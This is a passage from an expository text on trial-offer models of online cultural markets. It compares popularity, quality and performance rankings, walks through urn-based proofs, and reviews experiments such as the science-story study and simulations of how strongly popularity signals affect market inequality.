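The two-product market can also show what sales counts do without a sales ranking. Suppose every visitor sees the counts but gets the products in a new random order. When A has most of the sales, being listed first adds few trials for A, since most people would try it anyway, but many for B. B's share of sales therefore moves towards about 13% in every world, from above or below, but so slowly that early luck can keep the worlds' shares different for a very long time.

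The table gives the long-run results for all the designs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for worlds where B leads and the second is for worlds where A leads. Efficiency is purchases per trial, averaged over worlds.

| Order | Counts | B's share | Gini | Unpredictability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Hidden | 38% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Random | Shown | 13% | 0.37 | Falls slowly towards 0 | 0.74 |
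| Most recent purchase first | Hidden | 33% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Best-selling first | Hidden | 69% or 15% | 0.19 or 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Best-selling first | Shown | Nearly 100% or 0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

If a site hides its counts but keeps sorting by sales, the winner's lead should shrink, but chance will still help decide which product wins. If it keeps the counts but stops sorting by sales, the market may stay concentrated, but the same products should win more consistently. The experiments with science stories fit this pattern. Ranking by popularity made the winners unpredictable even when no counts were shown, while showing counts with stories in other orders mainly increased inequality. The effects in the table are extreme because the example has only two positions, with very different visibility.

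Changing list position or displayed popularity matters most early on, when a few purchases can decide the order. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that sites could rank new items at random, or hide their popularity until they have enough votes. Once the order is good, showing popularity counts can help. In simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues, performance ranking produced more downloads than a random order even without counts, and showing them increased downloads further.

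## Ranking by quality and why the best product wins in theory

If a site ranks by quality, early luck cannot move a product up the list, although it can still influence visitors through displayed sales counts. In *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets*, Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2016) proved that, under quality ranking in the trial-offer model, position bias raises expected purchases, displaying past purchases raises them further, and the best product eventually takes the whole market. Their proofs assume that the site knows which products are better and that no two are equally good.

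### Why position and counts both help

The expected number of purchases from the next visitor is the average quality of the products, weighted by how likely the visitor is to try each one. Position bias gives the top of the list more weight, so putting the better products there raises the average. In the market of two products, A has quality 0.8 and B has 0.5. If both places were equally visible, the first visitor would buy with probability 0.65. With visibilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability is 0.73 when A is on top and 0.57 when B is.

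Displaying purchases adds to this gain. People who try A are more likely to buy than people who try B, so A's share of purchases is larger than its share of trials, and each purchase attracts later visitors to the product bought. Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that under quality ranking, the expected number of purchases per visitor never falls from one visitor to the next. In the example, it rises from 0.733 for the first visitor to 0.747 for the second.

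Popularity ranking offers no such guarantee. Suppose B is ranked first, with an accumulated popularity of 5 against A's 1. The next visitor buys with probability 0.5162 and the one after that with probability 0.5156. The probability falls slightly even as the market collects more data, because most new purchases go to B, the weaker product.

### An urn that fills with one colour

The proof that the best product wins uses the urn described earlier, in which a purchase of product i adds balls of its colour in proportion to its visibility times its quality. These amounts are fixed under quality ranking, at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B, whereas under popularity ranking they change whenever the order changes.

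B still has a 15% chance of making the first sale. If it does, B's balls have a total weight of 0.20 and A's have 0.56, so A has a 74% chance of making the next sale. Under popularity ranking, B would have moved to the top and had an 81% chance of making that sale. On average, B gets only about three of the first 1,000 purchases.

For the general proof, Van Hentenryck and colleagues compared each colour's growth with the average growth in the urn. If xᵢ is the share of balls of colour i and gᵢ is the number that a purchase of i adds, then on average xᵢ changes in proportion to

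xᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ gⱼxⱼ)

The sum is the average number of balls that a purchase adds. A colour gains share if its gᵢ is above that average and loses share if it is below. The colour with the largest g is always above the average as long as other colours remain. The logarithm of the ratio of its share to any other colour's share therefore keeps growing, and every other share shrinks towards zero.

An actual market follows this average path only roughly, because each purchase is random. But each new purchase changes the shares less as the urn fills, so the random deviations die out. An urn with only B's colour would also stay that way, since nobody could ever draw A. That state is unstable, however, because even a few of A's balls would multiply faster than B's. The theorem therefore holds "almost surely" (with probability 1), provided every product starts with some appeal.

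The argument works for any number of products and, as described earlier, for any fixed order. Quality ranking differs from other fixed orders by putting the best product in the most visible place, so that product must have the largest g. The result depends on the site showing sales in proportion to their true numbers, since a weaker signal can leave several products with lasting market shares.

### Products of equal quality

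Two products that are equally good and equally visible end up with random market shares. These shares follow a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its spread depends on the products' starting appeals. When both appeals are 1, a product's share differs by about 0.33 on average between two parallel worlds. When both are 10, chance has less influence, and the average difference is about 0.12.

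Position bias changes this, because a site has to put one of the two products first. If it always puts the same one first, that product takes the whole market, even though visitors would have been just as happy with the other. The outcome is perfectly predictable, but it depends on how the site breaks ties.

### Looking one visitor ahead

Performance ranking chooses the best order for the next visitor, but it doesn't always sell more than quality ranking over several visitors. In the earlier example of three products, quality ranking yields more expected purchases over two visitors. The products have qualities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and appeals of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, and the places have visibilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.01. The table shows what the first visitor may do under each ranking and how many purchases to expect from the second visitor in each case.

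| First visitor buys | Probability, quality ranking | Second visitor's expected purchases | Probability, performance ranking | Second visitor's expected purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product with quality 0.8 | 15.6% | 0.783 | 2.0% | 0.783 |
| Product with quality 0.5 | 27.8% | 0.494 | 43.2% | 0.496 |
| Product with quality 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.380 | 1.1% | 0.423 |
| Nothing | 54.2% | 0.458 | 53.7% | 0.463 |

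Performance ranking is at least as good in every row because it always picks the best order for the next visitor. But quality ranking makes the first row almost eight times as likely, and the second visitor is much more likely to buy in that row. Averaged over the rows, the second visitor makes 0.517 purchases under quality ranking and 0.483 under performance ranking. Adding the first visitor's 0.458 and 0.463 gives the totals of 0.975 and 0.946.

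The reason lies in how performance ranking sorts products. Abeliuk and colleagues showed that it puts them in order of

aᵢ(qᵢ − λ)

where aᵢ is accumulated popularity and λ is the expected number of purchases from the next visitor. A product belongs near the top if it is better than average and people are already inclined to try it. In the example, λ is 0.463, so the best product scores 0.01 × 0.337 = 0.0034 and the middle one 0.1 × 0.037 = 0.0037. The middle product wins the top place by a hair.

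Once the middle product starts selling, this can last. With these figures, nobody has bought the best product after 1,000 purchases in about 92% of markets under performance ranking and about 43% under quality ranking. Both percentages are so high because the best product has extremely little appeal, worth a hundredth of a download. In the models that Krumme and colleagues fitted to MusicLab, an average song's appeal was worth between 4 and 19 downloads.

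In a market of two products, the two rankings always agree because the average λ lies between the two qualities. The better product therefore has a positive score and the worse one a negative score.

Abeliuk and colleagues proved that under performance ranking, expected downloads per visitor never fall over time, whatever the products' appeals and qualities. When visitors cannot see download counts, performance ranking is the best possible policy, and its expected downloads stay constant. If the counts are shown, expected downloads start at the same level and can only rise, so on average performance ranking produces more downloads than any ranking with hidden counts.

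A site needs much more information to find the ranking that maximizes a visitor's expected purchases, including every product's appeal and the visibility of every place, than to rank by quality, which requires only the order of the qualities. But quality ranking has a weaker guarantee for any single visitor. Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that its expected purchases may be lower than the best possible by a factor of up to v₁/vₙ, the visibility of the most visible place divided by that of the least visible. With the visibilities they used to imitate MusicLab, that factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

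### Simulated markets

Van Hentenryck and colleagues compared the rankings in simulations with 50 songs, 20,000 plays and 400 runs. The simulated site estimated each song's quality from ten trial plays and updated the estimates as downloads came in. In two of the four settings, the songs' appeal was unrelated to their quality, and in the other two, the best songs had the least appeal.

Quality ranking and performance ranking produced similar numbers of downloads when appeal and quality were unrelated, but quality ranking produced more when the best songs had the least appeal. Both produced many more downloads than popularity ranking or a random order.

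Quality ranking was also more predictable than popularity ranking. When appeal and quality were unrelated, the best song received the most downloads in every run under quality ranking, and its total hardly varied. Under performance ranking, the same song usually came first, but its total varied more. Under popularity ranking, it got very few downloads in some runs. Van Hentenryck and colleagues report that the contrast also held when better songs tended to have less appeal.

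Abeliuk and colleagues traced the remaining unpredictability of performance ranking to songs whose appeal multiplied by quality is nearly the same. A site can therefore identify the possible winners in advance, but it cannot predict which of them will win.

The simulations show that the best song can pull ahead within 20,000 plays, which the theorem alone does not show. But the simulated listeners follow the trial-offer model exactly, so the simulations are not evidence that real listeners behave this way.

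### One predictable winner

Quality ranking removes the uncertainty about which product wins, but there is still a single winner, as the long-run results for the two-product market show. The first row repeats the earlier result for popularity ranking with visible counts.

| Order | Counts | B's share | Gini | Unpredictability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling first | Shown | Nearly 100% or 0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
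| Best quality first | Hidden | 15% | 0.35 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Best quality first | Shown | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

With counts visible, both rankings end in a monopoly, so the Gini coefficient reaches its maximum for a market of two products. The rankings differ in unpredictability and in how often a trial ends in a purchase. Under quality ranking, the monopoly is also the most efficient outcome, because efficiency is highest when everyone tries the best product.

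A site that ranks by quality can reduce concentration by hiding its purchase counts. In the example, this lowers the HHI from 1 to 0.74, but 7 more trials in every 100 end without a purchase. Product B keeps a 15% share because some people still prefer its name or appearance.

The monopoly is harder to justify when products are nearly equal. If A had a quality of 0.80 and B 0.79, B would still end up with no share of the market, yet splitting the trials evenly between them would reduce purchases by only one in every 200 trials. In *Taming the Matthew Effect in Online Markets with Social Influence*, Berbeglia and Van Hentenryck (2017) designed a strategy for this case that combines randomisation with segmentation, in which the site divides the market into separate parts. They found that the best products then end with reasonably close shares if their qualities are close, and that the loss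 of efficiency is acceptable.

### How long the best product needs

The theorem describes a market that runs forever. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) studies how long the better of two competitors takes to get ahead permanently. It uses the same two-colour urn, with one competitor's colour growing r times as fast as the other's. In a ranked market, r is one product's visibility times quality divided by the other's. The contest ends at the last tie, after which the better competitor keeps the lead.

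They proved that the chance of the contest lasting beyond t purchases falls as a power of t. Without any influence from past purchases, it would fall exponentially, which is much faster. The power depends on r and on x, the better product's starting appeal. The chance falls no faster than

t^(−(r − 1)x)

Suppose the best two songs in a long list have qualities of 0.62 and 0.60, and the top place is 1.07 times as visible as the next one. Then r is about 1.1. If the better song starts with an appeal of 1, running the market a thousand times longer at most halves the chance that the contest is still undecided. In the two-product market, r is 5.6, and doubling the time reduces that chance by a factor of at least about 14.

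A contest can last longer when one competitor has a small advantage than when the competitors are equal. Between equals, whoever gets ahead by luck usually stays ahead, so the contest ends early. A slightly better competitor eventually overtakes a rival that got ahead by luck, but it gains ground very slowly. Jiang and colleagues call this the "struggle of the fittest". The leader rarely changes along the way, so a shop could see a weaker product lead for years with no sign that the order is about to change.

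Larger starting appeals make early luck less important. Altszyler, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence*, simulated two equally visible products, one with 80% of the other's quality. When both started with an appeal of 1, in 20% of runs the worse product was ahead after 1,000 purchases. When both started with much larger appeals, the runs differed far less.

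### Appeal can make up for quality for a while

Altszyler and colleagues were mainly interested in products with a short life, such as phones that leave the market after about two years. A company with the worse phone may not care that it would lose eventually, if an advertising campaign can keep it ahead until then. They replaced the random purchases with their average path and solved the resulting equations. If the better product's accumulated popularity has grown by a factor of k, the worse product's has grown by a factor of

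k^(q/Q)

where q and Q are the qualities of the worse and the better product.

For example, suppose A and B are equally visible and A starts with an appeal of 1. When A has made 1,000 sales, its accumulated popularity has grown 1,001-fold, and B's has grown by a factor of 1,001^(0.5/0.8), or about 75. B has then made as many sales as A if it started with an appeal of about 13.5. To be level after a million sales each, B would have to start with an appeal of about 178.

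The trade-off is logarithmic, so each equal drop in quality multiplies the appeal a product needs. If B's quality were 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would need an appeal of about 33 to match A's first 1,000 sales, and at 0.3 it would need 81. Over a very short period, when purchases are still few compared with the appeals, the trade-off is linear, and a product half as good needs only twice the appeal to sell equally well.

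Ranking by quality makes it much harder for appeal to make up for lower quality. Putting A on top changes the quality ratio from 0.5/0.8 to 0.10/0.56, so B's accumulated popularity grows only about 3.4-fold while A's grows 1,001-fold. To match A's first 1,000 sales, B would now need an appeal of about 410 instead of 13.5. But visitors would still see B's name, and a famous brand may well have that large an advantage over an unknown one.

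### Newcomers, different tastes and several trials

The model has a fixed set of products, so it doesn't cover what happens when a better one arrives late. Suppose A has an accumulated popularity of 10,000 when a product with quality 0.9 enters the market with an appeal of 1. The site ranks by quality, so it puts the newcomer on top straight away. The newcomer's weight is 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63 and A's is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 1,600, so the newcomer gets about one in 2,500 purchases at first. On the average path, the market needs roughly 450,000 more purchases before the two are equally popular. If the site hid its counts and both products had an appeal of 1, the newcomer would get 80% of purchases from the start. The monopoly theorem still applies, but A's earlier sales delay the better product so long that other products may arrive in the meantime.

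The site would also have to know the newcomer's quality before anyone had tried it, but in practice it must estimate quality from trials. A product's quality may also change, for example when a game gets an update or a hotel changes owners. If another product becomes the best, it faces the same delay as a newcomer.

In the model, the best product is the one the average visitor is most likely to buy. Suppose 60% of visitors would always buy A and never B, while the other 40% would do the opposite. A then has a quality of 0.6 and B of 0.4, so a quality ranking puts A first for everyone. If all later visitors tried only A, 40% of them would leave without buying anything, although the site sells a product they would have bought.

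The basic model lets each visitor try only one product, while real visitors may go on to try another. This simplification matters less than it may seem. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (Van Hentenryck, 2016) shows that a market with further trials can be turned into an equivalent market with one trial per visitor. Under a natural model of when people continue, ranking by quality gives the same order in both markets, and displaying past purchases still helps. However, the performance ranking calculated for the equivalent market may not be the best order for the original one.

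## An experiment that compared the two rankings

The evidence for quality ranking so far comes from proofs and simulations. Abeliuk and colleagues tested quality ranking with people in 2017. They put ten science stories on a website, ordered them by popularity for some visitors and by estimated quality for others, and ran each version in four parallel worlds.

### Ten stories and four policies

The stories were press releases about discoveries on *Science* magazine's lists of breakthroughs for 2013 and 2014. The researchers wanted news that would not go stale within days, because the experiment ran for two months. They recruited 1,621 unpaid participants through Google ads. Each participant saw a column of titles and short summaries, clicked only one story, read it, and then had to say whether they recommended it. About four in five skipped the questions about age, language and education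 at the end, so we know little about who they were.

The site assigned each visitor at random to one of four policies, with recommendations in the role of purchases:

- Popularity ranking, with a popularity bar for each story. The bar was full for the leader and shorter for the others in proportion to their recommendations.
- Quality ranking, with the same kind of bar.
- Quality ranking without bars.
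- Random order, also without bars.

Each world had between 93 and 108 visitors. Between about a third and a half of readers recommended what they had read, so a world collected only around 40 recommendations across all ten stories. The researchers did not run a popularity ranking without bars, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of ordering by popularity from the effect of displaying popularity.

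### What happened under each policy

The table gives the average share of recommendations that went to the top story, the average Gini coefficient, and the story that came first in each world. Story names are shortened headlines, so "Sleep" stands for *To Sleep, Perchance to Clean*.

| Policy | Top story's share | Gini | Winners in worlds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, with bars | 50% | 0.57 | Birds, Brain chips, Fermions, Sleep |
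| Quality, with bars | 35% | 0.52 | Brain chips, Brain chips, Sleep, Sleep |
| Quality, without bars | 27% | 0.45 | Mini-organs, Sleep, Sleep, Youth serum |
| Random, without bars | 19% | 0.35 | Sleep, Birds, Youth serum, Brain chips |

Popularity ranking was the least predictable policy, and it was significantly less predictable than quality ranking with bars (p < 0.01). A different story won in each of its four worlds, and two of the winners, Birds and Fermions, were among the stories that readers were less likely to recommend. Under quality ranking with bars, only two stories won, and readers liked them about equally well.

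The random order also produced four different winners, but its outcomes were much more alike. A winner with 19% of about 40 recommendations has seven or eight, perhaps one more than the runner-up, so market shares hardly change when a different story wins. Under popularity ranking the winner had half the market, so a change of winner moved a large share from one story to another.

Early visitors had a lot of influence when the site ranked by popularity. In two of the four worlds, the first story anyone recommended won. In the other two, the winner was the second most recommended story among the first five visitors. Early recommendations also mattered under quality ranking with bars, though less. In one of those worlds, the story that started on top drew many clicks and stayed there for the first quarter of the experiment.

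Concentration rose with each step away from the random order. Ranking by quality without bars raised the Gini coefficient by 0.10, adding bars raised it by another 0.07, and switching from quality to popularity added 0.05. The researchers report no significance test for these differences. Part of the inequality is due to chance in a small crowd. If 40 people each recommended one of ten equally attractive stories, the Gini coefficient would average about 0.25, and the top story would get about 18% of the recommendations. Inequality under the random order was not far above that level.

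The paper does not report an HHI, but the top story's share limits what it could be. If the top story has 50% of recommendations, the HHI is at least 0.28, well above the US threshold of 0.18 for a highly concentrated market. If it has 35%, the HHI is between 0.17 and 0.35, so quality ranking with bars probably also produced a highly concentrated market by that standard.

Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that quality ranking makes a market more efficient, because it consistently promoted well-liked stories. They infer this from which stories became most popular and do not compare recommendations per visitor. That comparison would probably have shown little difference, because the stories' estimated qualities ranged only from about 0.35 to 0.50. Even sending every reader to the best story would have added fewer than ten recommendations per hundred readers.

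A story's position did not detectably change how often its readers recommended it. The lowest p value for any of the ten stories was 0.57, although each combination of story and position had only about 16 readers on average. Position did affect clicks. The top place drew around 40% of them when the site displayed bars, up from 30% under random order. Some of that increase may come from the stories, because a ranked list tends to put the more attractive ones on top.

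### One quality order for every world

The researchers estimated each story's quality from readers in all 16 worlds and updated the estimate after every action, so at any moment the quality order was the same in every world that used it. Each popularity ranking used only its own world's recommendations.

This helps quality ranking look predictable in two ways. First, a shared order tends to make outcomes more alike across the worlds, whether or not it ranks the stories correctly. If the site had listed the stories alphabetically in all four worlds, the same stories would have had the best places everywhere, and the outcomes would probably have been more alike than under four separate popularity rankings.

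The shared estimate was also far more accurate than any single world could have produced. Each world had about 100 readers for ten stories, or around ten readers per story. A recommendation rate estimated from ten readers has a standard error of about 0.16, which is as wide as the whole range of qualities in the experiment. Pooling all 16 worlds gave about 160 readers per story by the end and cut the error to about 0.04, which is still too large to separate stories whose qualities differ by only a few percentage points.

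The winners under quality ranking with bars may reflect this shared order. Brain chips won in worlds 1 and 2, and Sleep won in worlds 3 and 4. The researchers opened eight of the 16 worlds first, two for each policy, and the other eight two weeks later. The paper does not state whether the numbering follows that schedule, but if it does, the winner may have depended on which story had the highest shared estimate when a world opened.

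Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a shop or news site has only one world, and that past activity could bias any quality estimate made from it. Their experiment shows that sharing a good estimate of quality between worlds makes their results more alike. To find out whether quality ranking would do the same when each world uses its own data, the researchers would have had to give each world its own estimate or pool the popularity counts as well.

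### Four worlds per policy

The statistical evidence is weaker than a p value below 0.01 suggests. Four worlds form six pairs, and the researchers compared the six pairs under one policy with the six under the other. But each world belongs to three of the six pairs, so the pairs are not independent measurements. A stricter test would shuffle whole worlds between the two policies and count how often the shuffled worlds give a gap at least as large. There are only 70 ways to split eight worlds into two groups of four, so that test could not give a p value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

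The comparisons that found no significant difference are weaker evidence still. Abeliuk and colleagues describe quality ranking with bars as about as unpredictable as quality ranking without bars (p = 0.20) and random order without bars (p = 0.066). The second p value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so displaying popularity may well have made the market somewhat less predictable even under quality ranking.

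The researchers estimated that detecting differences of the size they saw would have taken 16 worlds per policy for the comparison with random order and 50 for the comparison with quality ranking without bars. At 100 visitors per world, that is about 1,600 and 5,000 visitors per policy. These estimates are rough because they assume that the differences they saw in a few small worlds are the true ones.

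### How far the market was from a monopoly

The market ended far from the monopoly that Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved would emerge in the long run. After about 100 visitors per world, the leading story under quality ranking with bars had 35% of recommendations, and the Gini coefficient was 0.52, compared with 0.9 for a monopoly among ten stories. The same story did not win in every world.

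These results don't contradict the theorem, which does not cover the first 100 visitors. The simulated markets in which the best song pulled ahead ran for 20,000 plays. The two leading stories were also about equally good, and in theory such contests take a very long time to settle.

The popularity bars also differed from the model's purchase counts. In the model, a product's pull grows with every purchase until its own appeal hardly matters. A bar shows only how popular a story is relative to the leader, and the leader's bar is full after one recommendation. If a full bar adds a fixed amount to a story's pull, the other stories' titles keep attracting some readers however long the market runs, so no story ever takes the whole market.

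In the experiment, popularity ranking was already more concentrated than quality ranking, a difference that does not appear in the long-run theory. In the two-product example, both rankings end in a monopoly if visitors see the counts. Under popularity ranking, the story with the fullest bar is always in the top place, so the bar and the place draw readers to the same story. Under quality ranking, the story with the fullest bar may be further down the list, which divides readers' attention. If the best story also collects the most recommendations over time, it will have both the fullest bar and the top place under either ranking, and the gap between the two policies should narrow.

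### Ten songs and no effect of popularity

Another experiment with ten items found that displayed popularity had no effect on market shares. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, invited 1,107 people, nearly all university students in Italy and Albania, to computer rooms where they could listen to ten American hits of the 1960s era. Almost none of the students knew the songs. Each had a budget of €1.98, enough for two songs at €0.99 each, and the researchers bought the songs they chose.

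A control group saw the songs in a grid, in random order and with no other information. A second group also saw star ratings, a third saw download counts, and a fourth got a recommendation after the first download. The ratings, counts and recommendations came from the control group's choices and never changed. No song's share of downloads in any of these groups differed significantly from its share in the control group, and the Gini coefficient stayed at about 0.3. However, people who saw download counts listened more, with 14.6 plays on average against 13.0.

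Antenore and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of songs. People rely on others' opinions when there is too much to examine, and these participants had time to hear everything. Participants spent about 17 minutes on the task, and in the control group every song got close to 10% of the plays. The trial-offer model also predicts this result. If popularity affects only which products people try, it cannot change the outcome when everyone tries all of them.

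The science-story experiment also had ten items, but each visitor could read only one. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the list people examine before they choose, not on its length alone. The supervised laboratory setting, which *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* gives as the other explanation, may have contributed. But Antenore, Leone and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment on the web in *Together We Buy, Alone I Quit*, and again found that ratings and recommendations raised activity without changing market shares.

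The ten-song experiment provides no evidence about predictability, because it had no parallel worlds and its counts did not change with participants' actions. The counts also reflected real preferences, so they steered people towards songs they were likely to choose anyway.

A fifth group provided something close to a second test of quality ranking. These participants saw the songs in a scrolling list, with three on the screen at a time, sorted by the control group's downloads. Because the control group had played all the songs about equally often, this order was nearly a ranking by conversion rate. The top two songs took 45% of downloads and plays became more unequal, but the Gini coefficient for downloads did not change significantly. Participants who heard most of the list did not concentrate their downloads much further, even with a good song in the most visible place.

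### Larger experiments

Two experiments from 2026 have many more worlds. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, which had 128 markets and 1,008 participants. Each participant picked a small black-and-white image from up to 12, altered it and added the result to the market. In half of the markets, participants could see how often others had picked each image. Showing these counts raised the Gini coefficient from 0.61 to 0.69 (p < 0.001), about as much as the bars did under quality ranking in the science-story experiment. The evidence that visible popularity increases inequality is therefore much stronger than four worlds alone could provide. The experiment did not compare ranking rules.

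Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the MusicLab design with AI language models in place of listeners. Each simulated visitor chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Sorting the list by recommendations, as well as displaying the counts, made outcomes less predictable for 12 of the 13 models. When the researchers let each visitor examine 12 songs instead of four, outcomes became more predictable, which fits the explanation for the ten-song result.

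Neither experiment ranked by quality. Burghardt and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the science-story experiment, tested a quality ranking that needs only one market, but only in simulations. Their method estimates which of two answers is better from the votes, weighting each vote according to the answer's position at the time. After 20 to 50 votes, it put the better answer first at least as often as popularity ranking did, and its advantage grew with more votes. It still did about as well as popularity ranking, or much better, when the researchers gave it wrong values for how strongly position affects people. But the simulated voters followed the model that the method uses to interpret votes, and real voters may not.

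## How strongly popularity is signalled and how unequal the market becomes

In the trial-offer model, once a product has many sales, doubling them doubles its pull on the next visitor. This is why visible counts end in a monopoly even under quality ranking. Real buyers may respond less steeply to popularity, or more steeply. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues explored both possibilities in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* by raising each product's market share to a power r. The chance that product i makes the next sale is then

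wᵢmᵢʳ / Σⱼ wⱼmⱼʳ

where mᵢ is its market share and wᵢ is the visibility of its place multiplied by its quality. At r = 1, a product with twice the share has twice the pull. At r = 0.5 it has 1.4 times the pull, and at r = 2 four times. At r = 0 visitors ignore past sales, as if the site had hidden its counts. Appeal is only a head start in this version, since the model treats it as sales made before the market opened.

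### Three outcomes from one exponent

A product gains market share when its chance of making the next sale is larger than the share it already has. Dividing one by the other gives a growth rate proportional to

wᵢmᵢ^(r − 1)

At r = 1, a product's growth rate doesn't depend on its market share, so the product with the largest visibility × quality always grows fastest and ends with the whole market. If r is below 1, a product grows faster the smaller its share is, so no product ever disappears. If r is above 1, a larger share brings faster growth, and a product that gets far enough ahead can take over the market even if its visibility × quality is low.

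For r below 1, the shares stop moving when every product has the same growth rate. Setting wᵢmᵢ^(r − 1) equal to one constant for all products and solving for mᵢ gives

mᵢ = wᵢ^(1/(1 − r)) / Σⱼ wⱼ^(1/(1 − r))

Maldonado and colleagues proved that if the order is fixed and every product starts with some appeal, the market reaches these shares with probability 1. Early luck and the size of the head start do not affect the final shares.

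In the two-product market under quality ranking, w is 0.56 for A and 0.10 for B. At r = 0.5 the exponent 1/(1 − r) is 2, so the shares are in the ratio 0.314 to 0.010, and A gets 97% and B 3%. If both places were equally visible, only quality would count, and the ratio would be 0.64 to 0.25, with 72% for A and 28% for B. Most of the inequality in this example therefore comes from the steep drop in visibility.

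Downloads are less concentrated when the places in a list differ less in visibility. One simulation used five songs with qualities from 0.80 to 0.60 and visibilities from 0.80 to 0.58. By the formula, at r = 0.5 the best song gets 34% of downloads and the worst 10%, for a Gini coefficient of 0.23 and an HHI of 0.24. At r = 0.75 the best song gets 49%, and the Gini coefficient rises to 0.43 and the HHI to 0.33. At r = 1 the best song would get every download.

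The market's starting position also matters for longer when r is higher. The proof implies that its influence shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − r), where n is the number of purchases. Reducing that influence to a tenth takes 100 times as many purchases at r = 0.5 and 10,000 times as many at r = 0.75. In the simulation with five songs, shares settled after about 10,000 visitors when r was 0.5 or less.

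With r above 1, a fixed order no longer guarantees a particular winner. If r = 2 in the two-product market, A is on top and each product starts with an appeal of 1, B grows faster than A once B has about 85% of the market, which it can reach with a few early sales in a row. In nearly one market in a hundred, nobody ever buys A, although A is better and more visible. In 40 simulated markets with 50 songs and a million visitors each, outcomes barely varied for r up to 1, but at r = 1.25 different songs dominated different markets. The proof for r above 1 is less complete than the one for r below 1. It shows that the market can't stay at the point where every product has a share, but with four products, for example, it rules out all outcomes where two or three products share the market only if r is above 2.

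The value of r that describes real buyers is uncertain. Krumme and colleagues assumed r = 1 when they fitted their model to MusicLab, and none of the experiments described so far varied r. Some evidence suggests much lower values. In van de Rijt's petition example, raising the displayed number of signatures at least 10,000-fold persuaded only five more people in every hundred to sign. If signing were like choosing a product, that would mean an r of about 0.02.

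A site has some control over r because it decides what to display. Showing the square root of sales would lower r from 1 to 0.5, if visitors respond to the displayed number in the same way as before. But a shop that shows "32" for a product with 1,000 sales would need to explain the number. Coarse labels such as "over 1,000 sold" may also lower r, though this is a guess.

### A weaker signal under popularity ranking

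These results hold for a fixed order, but popularity ranking changes the order as sales come in. The figures below are calculated from the model for the two-product market. Quality ranking always leads to the "A on top" columns, while popularity ranking can lead to either set of columns.

| r | A on top: B's share | A on top: efficiency | B on top: B's share | B on top: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
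| 0 | 15% | 0.73 | 69% | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.76 | 74% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.79 | 83% | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 96% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.50 |

At r = 0.5, B, the worse product, can settle in the top place with 83% of sales, and ranking by popularity then keeps it there. The formula gives B more than half the market whenever its w in the top place exceeds A's w in second place. This condition is the same at every r in the table, so a weaker signal makes B's lead smaller but does not remove it.

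When A and B both start with an appeal of 1, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of markets where B ends up ahead from 35% to about 32%. The average difference in market share between two parallel worlds falls from 0.45 to about 0.35. The HHI falls from 1 to 0.94 in worlds where A leads and to 0.71 in worlds where B leads. Flattening the signal reduces concentration somewhat, but this market remains hard to predict. A flatter signal may help more in a long list, where a good song can climb one place at a time. In simulations by Maldonado and colleagues, popularity ranking gave less erratic results at r = 0.5 than at r = 1, but the results still varied much more than under quality ranking.

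The problem comes from the strict order, which makes a product far more visible as soon as it sells one more unit than its rival. A site could instead let visibility rise gradually with market share, for example by showing better-selling products at the top more often. Zhu and colleagues model popularity ranking this way, with visibility proportional to market share raised to a power β. This has the same effect as raising the exponent from r to r + β. If r is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the two-product market behaves as if r were 0.75 and both places were equally visible. B then gets 13% in every world, so the market is predictable. It becomes unpredictable again only if r + β is above 1.

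Hashemi and colleagues found that the effect strengthened similarly with language models. Adding a ranking to visible counts moved the results further from the models' independent choices in 12 of 13 cases.

### The price of a flatter signal

When the better product is on top, a weaker signal leads to fewer purchases. In the table, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces efficiency from 0.80 to 0.79, and hiding the counts reduces it to 0.73. When the worse product is on top, a weaker signal raises efficiency because more people find the better one.

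When r is below 1, displaying popularity can do worse than displaying nothing. Maldonado and colleagues give an example with two equally visible products, where the better one has quality 1 and appeal 1 and the other has quality 0.4 and appeal 0.3. Without a signal, people choose by the appeal of the names alone. They try the products in the ratio 1 to 0.3, and 86% of trials end in a purchase. With a signal at r = 0.5, which flattens the differences in sales, the ratio settles at 1 to 0.4 and the share of trials ending in a purchase drops to 83%.

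Quality ranking is also no longer guaranteed to be the best order. In a second example, r is 0.3 and three products have qualities of 1, 0.261 and 0.002. Quality ranking yields 0.80 purchases per trial. Swapping the second- and third-best products yields 0.92, because the worst product draws fewer people away from the best one. A shop is unlikely to put a product almost nobody wants in second place, and the example needs one product to be far better than the rest, but it shows that the guarantee for quality ranking depends on r being 1.

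Zhu, Cheung and Xie found a compact way to describe this trade-off in *Stability and Efficiency of Personalised Cultural Markets* (2023). If all consumers are alike, the market moves towards the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of efficiency and diversity. When products are equally visible, that sum is

r × Σᵢ sᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − r) × H

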